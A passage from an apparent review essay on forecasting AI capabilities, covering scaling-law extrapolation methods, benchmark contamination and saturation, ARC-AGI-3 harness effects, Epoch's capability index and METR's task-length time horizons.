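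No single curve describes the other tasks. Performance on some falls as models grow, and on a few it falls and then rises. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study, also led by Lourie, in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

### Forecasts from models that already exist

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models, and a single public family usually contains only three to five sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training altogether by pooling public models from many developers. Families differ in how much ability they get from a given amount of compute, so the researchers replaced compute with a measure of ability that applies to all of them. Their method has four steps:

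1. Collect the scores of many models on standard benchmarks. The main analysis covered 77 base models from 21 families, with tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.
2. Find the weighted average of the benchmarks on which the models differ most, then the one that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. Statisticians call this principal component analysis. The first average explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three explained about 97%.
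3. Describe each model by its values on these three factors. Ruan and colleagues interpret them as general ability, reasoning and programming.
4. Take the weaker models that already have scores on a new task, and fit a curve from their three factors to those scores. Then insert the factors of a stronger model.

The fitted curve is a straight line in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

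log-odds of success ≈ β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

S₁ to S₃ are the model's factors, and the β and α are fitted constants. With one factor, for example, suppose models with values of 1, 1.5 and 2 score 12%, 27% and 50% on a new task. Their log-odds are about −2, −1 and 0, so log-odds rise by 2 for each unit of the factor. A model with a value of 3 should have log-odds of 2, which is a score of 88%.

Ruan and colleagues fitted curves on 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested them on 30 stronger models. For arithmetic they lowered the cut-off, because too many of the small models were already nearly perfect. The forecasts were accurate on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, including unscrambling words. Often the weaker models had scored only slightly above chance, but the curves still predicted where performance would rise.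 Forecasts based directly on compute were much less accurate. The researchers also used weaker models' results to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and later checked them against 20 models released afterwards, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with good results.

This is some of the best evidence that a model's skills are correlated, as forecasts of rapid generalisation assume when they describe agents as strong or weak. But the evidence is weaker than the 97% figure makes it look, because the models ranged from tiny to very large, and any group that varied so much would show strong correlations. Reading, arithmetic and running speed would all be correlated in a group that ranged from toddlers to adults. The correlations are less informative about two models of similar strength. The benchmarks were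 also short questions with checkable answers, so the factors leave out open-ended work.

The method needs the stronger model's benchmark scores before it can forecast that model's result on another task, so it can give a reach forecast only for a model that already exists. Forecasting a future model would also require forecasting its factors. Within a model family, these rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the line differs between families. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, similarly compresses results from many benchmarks into a single ability score.

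### Getting more information from small models

Methods published in 2026 try to get more information from smaller models than their final scores provide. Tasks on which all the smaller models score near zero are the hardest to extrapolate, because curves that fit those scores equally well can predict almost any score for a larger model.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, published in November, make such tasks easier by degrees. One method puts the first part of a worked solution in front of the model and lets it finish. Another shows the whole solution with a random share of the words blanked out. Small models that fail the original problem begin to succeed with enough help, and scores rise smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model. The researchers fit one curve to both and then set the help to zero.

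The method works because revealing more of the solution substitutes for more compute at a fairly steady rate. Suppose that revealing another tenth of the solution raises scores as much as doubling the compute. If a model scores 25% when given five tenths of the solution, a model with 2⁵ = 32 times the compute should score 25% unaided.

The researchers tested the method on Delphi, a series of open models built for scaling research, and on four families of models trained further after pretraining. They always fitted it to the smaller models and forecast the larger ones. Across several mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard curve.

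The standard curve's forecast was too high in one test and too low in another. From the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it forecast a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model on a mathematics competition. The model scored 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by three points. On school mathematics problems, the standard curve's forecast for the largest Delphi model was 13 points too low. A hinted curve that used models with no more than a thousandth of that model's compute was within three points. In that test, a stronger model that had seen the solution gave the hint by influencing each word of the answer.

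When the researchers used one training run at each size instead of several, the average error of this version of the method on Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. They also excluded families in which every model scored zero from the main comparison, since a forecast of zero would be trivially right. The reported errors therefore give little indication of how often the method would forecast a rise that doesn't happen.

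When a task gives usable scores early in training, forecasters can use them to predict later scores. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to do this, using 144 training runs of models with up to a billion parameters, each scored on 66 tasks. Given the scores from the first 20% of a new run and the model's probabilities for individual words, the network forecasts scores for the other 80%. Its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the usual logistic curves, which convert average loss into a task score. The curves had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers gave them the true future loss.

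The network kept its advantage on models with up to 12 billion parameters, on a design unlike any in its training data, and on 13 held-out tasks. Its 80% prediction intervals contained 77.6% of results, which is close to calibrated. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves. About 90% of the improvement came from training a flexible network on the trajectory of past scores, and the rest came from the word-level probabilities.

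*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* found no clear skill among general-purpose language models at forecasting a run's later scores. The difference from Hu and colleagues' result may come from the training, since their network learned from thousands of score histories, or from the kinds of run. All 66 of the network's tasks have a fixed set of possible answers, and Hu and colleagues caution that tasks in which the model writes its own answer may behave differently.

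In October, Lourie and colleagues studied how small a useful experiment can be. They fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million, about eight times larger than the largest fitted model. The result depended on how many combinations of tuning settings they tried at each size. These settings include the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step of training. They could not recover a scaling law with four or 16 combinations per size, but it became visible with 64 and accurate with 256. This search is necessary for small models because few settings suit them. Only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

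Careful tuning didn't make long extrapolations reliable. When the researchers fitted curves to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, mainly because each gave a different value for the unavoidable loss, ε. In a comparison of two network designs, assuming the same ε for both changed which one looked better at very large sizes. Reporting only one curve would have made the extrapolation look much more certain than the data justified.

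Their method also assumes that models with equal loss have equal abilities, which is true only if the training data stays the same. It can therefore help a developer choose between network designs, but not between training datasets.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score a developer can hope to reach from a given amount of pretraining compute once further training is complete. It fits a boundary for each of six benchmarks that 98% of models should fall below, using results for about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the boundary is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

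The researchers then fitted the boundary to one period and checked it on the next. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. An error of two points can mean twice as many models above the boundary as expected, because only 2% should exceed it. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped only modestly. On hard mathematics the boundary kept rising, so forecasts from older models were too low.

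Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, forecast which models will do best on a task without running it. They give each model an expert's written solution and record how well the model predicts each word, because a model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step. From these records they compute 80 statistics, such as how often the expert's word is among the model's top five guesses, and learn which combination best ranks models.

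They tried this on 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and six hard benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming. They learned the combination from four benchmarks and a random 60% of the models, then used it to rank all 18 on the other two benchmarks. The rank correlation with the true order averaged 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss on general text. In a separate test, they used their statistics to forecast accuracy over an 18-fold increase in training compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

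The studies tested different kinds of extrapolation:

| Study | Larger models | Later models | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | yes, above a compute cut-off | yes, 20 later releases | no, the method needs weaker models' scores on the task |
| Hu and colleagues | yes, up to 12 billion parameters from runs of up to 1 billion | new families, but not split by date | yes, 13 withheld tasks |
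| Zhang and colleagues | no, only within the fitted compute range | yes, each period tested on the next | no |
| Patel and colleagues | only later stages of training runs | no | yes, two withheld benchmarks at a time |
| Lourie and colleagues | yes, about eight times larger | no | no, the forecasts are of loss |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | yes, including one with about 5,600 times the compute | no, the same families | no |

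None of the six studies in the table tested extrapolation to models that were much larger, released later and facing an unfamiliar task all at once. A forecast of rapid generalisation usually has to extrapolate in all three ways, so the studies' errors shouldn't serve as its error bars. Errors from separate extrapolations can add up, and nobody has measured the total.

### Reward training and the most capable models

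The formula for loss accounts for parameters and text but not for reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that on a test of broad professional knowledge, base models already scored close to the best that further training could reach, but on hard mathematics and instruction-following they scored far below it. This suggests that forecasts from pretraining compute should work better for what a model knows than for how well it reasons.

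A forecast based only on pretraining curves is likely to be too low where developers have found better ways to train models after pretraining, as progress in mathematics suggests. Reward training works best on tasks whose results can be checked, so such a forecast will probably underestimate progress on them. Forecasters cannot infer from these curves that gains will be equal on work that cannot be scored automatically.

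These studies include few direct measurements of how reward training scales. Patel and colleagues come closest, since their 18 models include several kinds of training after pretraining, but their method ranks finished models and does not forecast what more reward training would add. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that hints could help with scaling laws for reinforcement learning and with long tasks for agents, but they have not tested either use. On a long task, a hint might replay part of a successful attempt and let the model continue from there.

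The small size of the test models is another limit. The largest Delphi model took 10²³ FLOPs to train, about a third of what Wei and colleagues report for GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Extending a curve from there to a leading model of 2026 goes far beyond the range in which anyone has published a check of these methods.

Developers are better placed than outsiders to extrapolate from small models because they can train a series of them on the same data and with the same methods. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's training behaved very predictably across sizes. But a developer who changes the data between generations can no longer rely on the fixed link between loss and ability that Lourie and colleagues use.

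Outsiders often don't know a leading model's size, its training text or how much reward training it received. Ruan and colleagues could still include GPT-4 because their approach needs only benchmark scores. They warn that it does not account for contamination, and they did not test it on models that had extra training for the target task. If a developer trains heavily on problems like those in the standard benchmarks, the model's factors will rise without the same gain on other tasks, and the forecast for a new task will be too high. Training on the new task instead will make the forecast too low.

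Predicting when models will reach a given score also requires forecasting how quickly developers will increase compute and improve their methods. Many forecasters instead extend past scores over calendar time, which combines all the causes of progress in one trend. With either approach, people outside the companies have to rely mostly on released models' scores on public tests.

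## Benchmark scores and what they say about untested tasks

Public benchmark scores help a forecaster only if they predict performance on tasks that no benchmark includes. A score may be a poor predictor if the questions leaked into the training data, the developer trained the model on similar questions, or the benchmark consists of tasks chosen for being easy to mark. However, scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together, which would be surprising if each score reflected only preparation for its own test.

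### Leaked questions

The most direct check for contamination is to write a new test that matches the old one and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Scale AI, 2024) did this with GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems written to match GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. People solved both sets about equally often, and the solutions took similar numbers of steps. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the most capable models of the time showed very little drop. Models that gave the text of the old questions a higher probability tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised those questions.

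Some benchmarks now keep some questions hidden from the start, which makes it possible to check for leaks. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's science benchmark, which drew on more than 700 questions. The company published 160 and kept the rest hidden. If later models improve much faster on the published questions than on the hidden ones, the published ones have probably leaked into training data. A gap at one moment is weaker evidence, because reviewers selected the published questions, which may be harder or easier than the rest.

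A model's written reasoning can also reveal that its training data included benchmark material. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019, show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. Models receive the colours as numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta while solving a puzzle. This matches the benchmark's colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. eggsyntax's review had cited this model's success on the first version. The model's use of the code shows that ARC material was in its training data, but not that it had seen the answers, since the foundation keeps the official test puzzles private.

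### Training aimed at the test

Testing a model on rewritten questions cannot reveal whether its developer trained on the style of a test instead of its contents. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can do this. The developer asks a model to invent more puzzles of the same kind, has it solve them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that succeeded. Repeating the loop can produce millions of puzzles. If the private test resembles the public examples, almost every test puzzle will then be close to some training puzzle, and the model will need little new reasoning to solve it. The foundation believes that this happened with its first two benchmarks, "either incidentally or intentionally".

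A new version of a test can show how narrow a success was. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark and 3.0% on the second, which used the same grid format. The ARC Prize Foundation treats scores under 5% as noise. But the second benchmark was also harder, taking people about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30, so the drop does not measure the effect of preparation alone.

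Competitors have since prepared for the second benchmark too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on its private test this year, and that the winner reached 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the 2025 winner. A model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth as many as GPT-3, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That score gives little reason to expect the model to manage an unrelated task, such as drafting a tax appeal.

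The small model really can solve those puzzles. But preparation makes its success weaker evidence that it can do other tasks, because a system that is weak elsewhere now has a good chance of passing. TsviBT's "missing update" weakens the inference in the same way.

People can also build the preparation into the software around a model, called a harness, which passes it information and stores its notes. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, a harness built at Duke raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

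### Tasks that are easy to mark

A benchmark score can also be legitimate but come from tasks that differ from the work people care about. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Real jobs, such as getting a company's taxes in order, often lack these qualities. Lee expects a growing gap between the abilities researchers can measure and the ones people care about.

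FrontierScience tests models on two kinds of task in the same subjects. Former olympiad medallists and team coaches wrote its olympiad questions, which have a number, a formula or a short phrase as the answer. Scientists with doctorates or in doctoral training wrote its research problems, which represent parts of a real project and should take a researcher at least three to five hours. GPT-5.2, the best model overall in the first round of tests, scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research problems.

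Some of this gap comes from the marking. A grader model marks each research problem against a ten-point scheme, and seven or more points count as a success. A model that earned six points on every problem would therefore score 0%, while one that earned seven would score 100%. The question writers also discarded or changed problems that OpenAI's internal models handled well, so the scores probably understate what models can do on typical questions.

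The published research set has only 60 problems, so a score of 25% has a margin of about 11 points either way. GPT-5 also scored 25%, but a set this small could easily fail to show an improvement of several points between it and GPT-5.2. Several generations of models have followed, so the result is better evidence that the kind of task matters than of what models can do now. Even the research problems come with a clear question and a marking scheme, so they don't test how models handle work with unclear goals.

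### Saturation

Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. When MMLU, the exam benchmark from the survey of 18,972 judgements, was released in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and guessing would give 25%. Lee reports 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. By 2024 MMLU was saturated, meaning the best models scored so close to the top that the benchmark no longer distinguished between them.

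GPQA, a set of science questions that experts wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web, stopped being hard for the best models after about two years. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023 and GPT-5.2 later scored 92%, compared with 70% for human experts.

As scores near a test's maximum, progress appears to slow whether or not it has. Researchers then write harder tests, and scores start low again. When *Humanity's Last Exam*, a harder successor to MMLU, came out in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%. By April 2026 the best score was 44.7%. People can therefore reach very different views of AI depending on whether they look at an old test with scores near the maximum or a new one with low scores.

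### ARC-AGI-3 and the gap between setups

The ARC Prize Foundation designed its third benchmark to be hard to prepare for. It consists of 135 turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player receives no instructions and must find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, kept 110 of the games private, and made them unlike the public ones.

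The score depends on how efficiently a player learns. For each level that a model finishes,

level score = (actions a good human player needed / actions the model needed)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that needs ten times as many actions gets 1%.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It gave each game to ten members of the public and kept only games that at least two of them finished, so the figure does not mean that a typical person finishes every game.

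In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. This score is too low to be explained by models finishing levels slowly, so they must have been failing most levels. The testers stop a model after five times the human number of actions, so under the squared formula a model that finished every level would score at least about 4%.

Scores then rose quickly, and they depended heavily on the harness. With the foundation's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry from one move to the next. With a provider adapter, the model uses its developer's memory features, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense older material to make room.

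| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The July figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November figures come from Faisal. He also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with the adapter, an even wider gap than OpenAI's.

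Within each row, only the model's memory differs. Learning an unfamiliar game takes many moves, and a player who forgets the reasons for each move has to work them out again. In the July test, the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action.

Chollet's rule for a fair harness excludes software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. The adapter meets this rule, unlike the harness that took Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game. The 100% is therefore a real result for GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI's customers can use it. The standard score is more useful for comparing companies, because every model works under the same conditions.

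A forecaster predicting how well a model will do a job should ask which setup the job will resemble. If an employer's software discards the model's reasoning, the result may be closer to the standard one. The setup also matters when forecasting that a model cannot do something, because a failure shows only that the model failed with that harness. Anyone who had treated GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% as the limit of its ability would have underestimated it by about 30 points.

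Scores with the standard harness also rose from under 1% to 70% or more between March and November, so memory features do not explain most of the progress. This rise is good evidence that models have become better at learning unfamiliar rules. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and described the games as compact logical rules in its own shorthand.

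Developers may still have trained on invented games of this type, since *ARC-AGI-3* warns of that possibility and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Unlike most jobs, the games also have a fixed goal, which the player has to discover, and software that recognises a win immediately.

### When the questions are easy

Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, from November 2026, presents a test of the opposite kind, with 544 questions that are easy for people and cover 20 basic abilities. In one, the model sees a neon sign and must give the colour of the third letter of each word. Google wants to know whether a model gets such questions right every time, including when somebody changes them slightly. GSM1k made a similar check using a new version of a whole test.

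Google reports that the leading models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its launch.

Two models with the same high score on single tries can have very different patterns of error. Suppose each answers 97% of questions correctly. The first has a 97% chance of being right on each question, so it would get five tries in a row right on only about 86% of them. The second always gets the same 97% of questions right and the same 3% wrong, so it would get five in a row right on 97%. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would remove nearly all of the first model's errors but none of the second's, though a user who learned where the second model's weak spots lie could avoid them.

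To keep the exam up to date, Google is inviting the public to send in everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Selecting questions this way should expose more weaknesses than ordinary use would, so a score on the exam is not an estimate of how reliable models are on everyday questions. The exam is still useful to a forecaster because it tests for departures from the human pattern. A model that proves theorems may still misread a sign, and nobody could infer that from its mathematics scores.

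### A test with the answer removed from history

Testing for new ideas is harder than testing for unfamiliar games, because a benchmark normally needs known answers, and known answers end up in training data. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize Foundation plans a fourth benchmark for early 2027 with tasks that require inventing ideas. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a more radical experiment in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915 (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026).

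The design prevents contamination if the filter works. Later editions, wrongly dated scans and modern introductions to old books could let the answer in, and even a trace of it would spoil the result. Some of the ideas needed to reach the answer would legitimately be in the data. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and, in 1907, the idea that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Mathematicians had already developed most of the geometry he would need. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, so the system could check its work in at least one way.

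A success would be strong evidence that a language model can invent theories as well as apply them, although the testers would have to avoid questions that only somebody who knew the answer would ask. A failure would be much harder to interpret. Writing from before 1911 is a small fraction of the text used to train models today, so the system might simply be a poor language model. One discovery is also a sample of one. Tests with many cut-off years and many discoveries would give forecasters a success rate.

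### Why scores rise together

Despite these problems, scores on different tests can still be correlated, as they were in the data that Ruan and colleagues pooled. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI, compares this pattern with the one in human intelligence tests.

The most optimistic explanation is that one general ability underlies the scores. Alternatively, companies may prepare for all the prominent benchmarks at once, and those with the most money and computing power do so best. Under either explanation, a strong model should score well on the next well-known test, but the two lead to different predictions about tasks nobody prepares for.

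Epoch AI's index, the ECI, turns the correlation into a number. According to Lewis, it draws on about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have taken only a minority of the tests. The formula is

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. α measures how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar strength, which psychologists call discrimination. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Epoch chooses the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores, with adjustments for guessing and faulty questions.

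For example, suppose α is 1 and two models score 88% and 27% on the same benchmark. The stronger model is then 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and the weaker one is 1 unit below. If other models' results show that a second benchmark, which neither model has taken, is 3 units harder, and α is again 1, the formula gives a reach forecast of 27% for the stronger model and 2% for the weaker one.

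The single number doesn't show a model's particular strengths. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same ECI but scored 11 points apart on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. The index also treats each benchmark as one item, so it cannot show which questions a model got wrong. If a model cannot process images, the index ignores the vision benchmarks instead of counting them as failures. It also leaves out open-ended work because few benchmarks include it.

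A model's general capability score also depends on the mix of tests. If researchers add many hard programming benchmarks, programming counts for a little more of the score, and models that are good at programming rank higher.

### Equal steps in score and equal steps in ability

People often use benchmark scores to say how fast AI is improving. This requires not just a ranking but an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal amounts, as on a thermometer. Lewis argues that nobody has one for AI capability. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call that person 50% better.

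The value of a gain in score also depends on the purpose. For software that flies an aeroplane, the last fraction of a percentage point may matter more than all the earlier gains. For a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs, a success rate of a few per cent could be transformative.

Converting scores into units of capability does not solve the problem, because the size of a unit depends on the assumptions in the formula. MMLU shows this if the same kind of curve converts two of its historical gains, with an allowance for guessing at 25%:

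| Highest score assumed possible | GPT-2 to GPT-3 (32.4% to 43.9%) | GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 (86.4% to 90.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.12 units | 0.39 units |
| 93.5% | 1.15 units | 0.83 units |

Adjusting for the faulty questions more than doubles the later gain but barely changes the earlier one. The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Lewis notes that a clipped straight line fitted Epoch's data as well as the usual S-shaped curve did.

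This matters for a well-known claim that progress sped up in 2024. The ECI began rising faster around the middle of that year, when companies introduced reasoning models. Researchers were also releasing many new benchmarks then, mostly on mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, which suited the new models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. The same improvement in ability would raise scores more on such tests, and the formula may not have fully corrected for this. WeirdML, a single benchmark with lower discrimination, showed no acceleration.

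Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive", because it also fits a real acceleration that the formula measured correctly. The argument applies equally to claims that AI progress is stalling. New benchmarks that span a wider range of difficulty than the old ones could make real acceleration look like steady progress.

Changing the scale does not affect the ranking or many forecasts, such as whether a public model will pass 80% of a named set of legal tasks by the end of 2028. Extending a trend does not strictly require equal steps either. Suppose one index is 1, 2 and 3 in successive years, and a second index, which doubles with every point on the first, is 2, 4 and 8. Continuing each pattern gives 4 and 16, which is the same forecast in different units. A forecaster who knows how the indexes are related has no reason to be more alarmed by the second, even though its chart curves upward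 while the first is a straight line.

A forecaster still needs a reason to expect the pattern to continue and a way to connect a future score with something people care about. An index value of 200 has no meaning outside the index. Much of the appeal of measuring models by time horizon instead is that the results are in hours of human work, which people already understand.

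## Task-length measurements and their extrapolation

METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. It reports each model's horizon at success rates of 50% and 80%, and plots the horizons against the models' release dates. Many forecasts of AI progress extend the trend line, which is a timing forecast. Applying those horizons to work that METR did not test adds a reach forecast.

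### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its results, describes the current procedure:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.
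2. Skilled professionals try the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's human time, so attempts of 2, 4 and 8 hours give 4 hours.
3. The model makes six attempts at each task, using software that gives it tools. Staff look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring program.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that links the model's chance of success to the logarithm of human time.
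5. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes on the task, α rises with the model's strength, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance of success, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

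The hours measure how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. Separate jobs do not add up to one long task, so METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### One model's curve

METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its plot in May 2026, with horizons of about 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%. Those two points fix the whole curve. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39, and 16 hours is 2.37 doublings of 3.1 hours. The log-odds therefore fall by 1.39 / 2.37 ≈ 0.585 per doubling:

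log-odds of success = 0.585 × log₂(16 / t)

A one-hour task is four doublings shorter than 16 hours, which gives log-odds of 2.34, or a 91% chance of success. A forty-hour task is 1.32 doublings longer, which gives −0.77, or 32%.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success on the curve |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3.1 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |
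| 160 hours | 13% |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The hardest tasks in the suite that METR used for Mythos took people about 30 hours, according to Lee, so nobody had tested the model on forty-hour work. The estimate for forty-hour tasks depends on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a different curve, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. The success rate would then halve with every additional 16 hours of task length, and the model would complete about 18% of forty-hour tasks instead of 32%. That curve implies an 80% horizon of about five hours, so it fits Mythos's two measured points less well.

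These percentages are averages over tasks of a given length, and individual tasks differ a lot. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Somebody who knows only that a new task should take a person two hours can reasonably forecast a 50% chance of success. Somebody who has seen the model try several similar tasks should often be much more certain that it will succeed or that it will fail.

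### How fast the horizon grows

Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. The best models they tested, such as OpenAI's o3, reached about 110 minutes. They wrote that if the trend continued and carried over to real software work, AI would within five years automate many software tasks that take people a month. Going from 110 minutes to a working month of 160 hours requires about 6.4 doublings, which would take about 45 months at seven months each.

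In January 2026 METR (2026) released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. Tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the others. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. For models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days under the old suite to 131, and for those released since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89.

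The estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days partly because the tasks changed. On the new suite, the task-length estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Because GPT-4 is older, these changes made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the revised suite better overall. The old and new estimates for each model were generally within each other's margins of error. Most of the models were the same, so the shorter doubling time does not show that AI progress sped up in January.

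METR's next update, on 20 November 2026, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The yearly growth factor is 2^(12/d), where d is the doubling time in months, so small differences in d have large effects:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | From 16 hours to a working month (160 hours) | From 16 hours to a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 23 months | 49 months |
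| 131 days | 6.9 times | 14 months | 30 months |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 12 months | 25 months |
| 89 days | 17 times | 10 months | 20 months |

All four rates come from METR's measurements. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which means task length grows between 5 and 11 times a year.

The faster rates describe recent models better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of an hour on the revised suite, and Mythos Preview reached 16 hours about 14 months later, which is four doublings at about three and a half months each. It is less clear whether this pace will last. METR fits an exponential because straight-line and hyperbolic fits did worse on models released up to March 2025. It does not fit an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential,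 so a good exponential fit does not rule out a later slowdown. Progress could slow because developers have been increasing the share of computing power used for reinforcement learning from a low starting point, and they cannot keep multiplying that share.

### Clean tasks and real work

The writer Nathan Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic, and METR accepts much of this criticism. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who attempt them know no more about the project than the model does. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer, not by somebody who already knows the project. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when it was checked automatically.

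An eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a professional's day of work. Results inside companies also suggest a large gap between measured horizons and performance on real work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, while the Mythos curve gives a success rate of about 80% at three hours.

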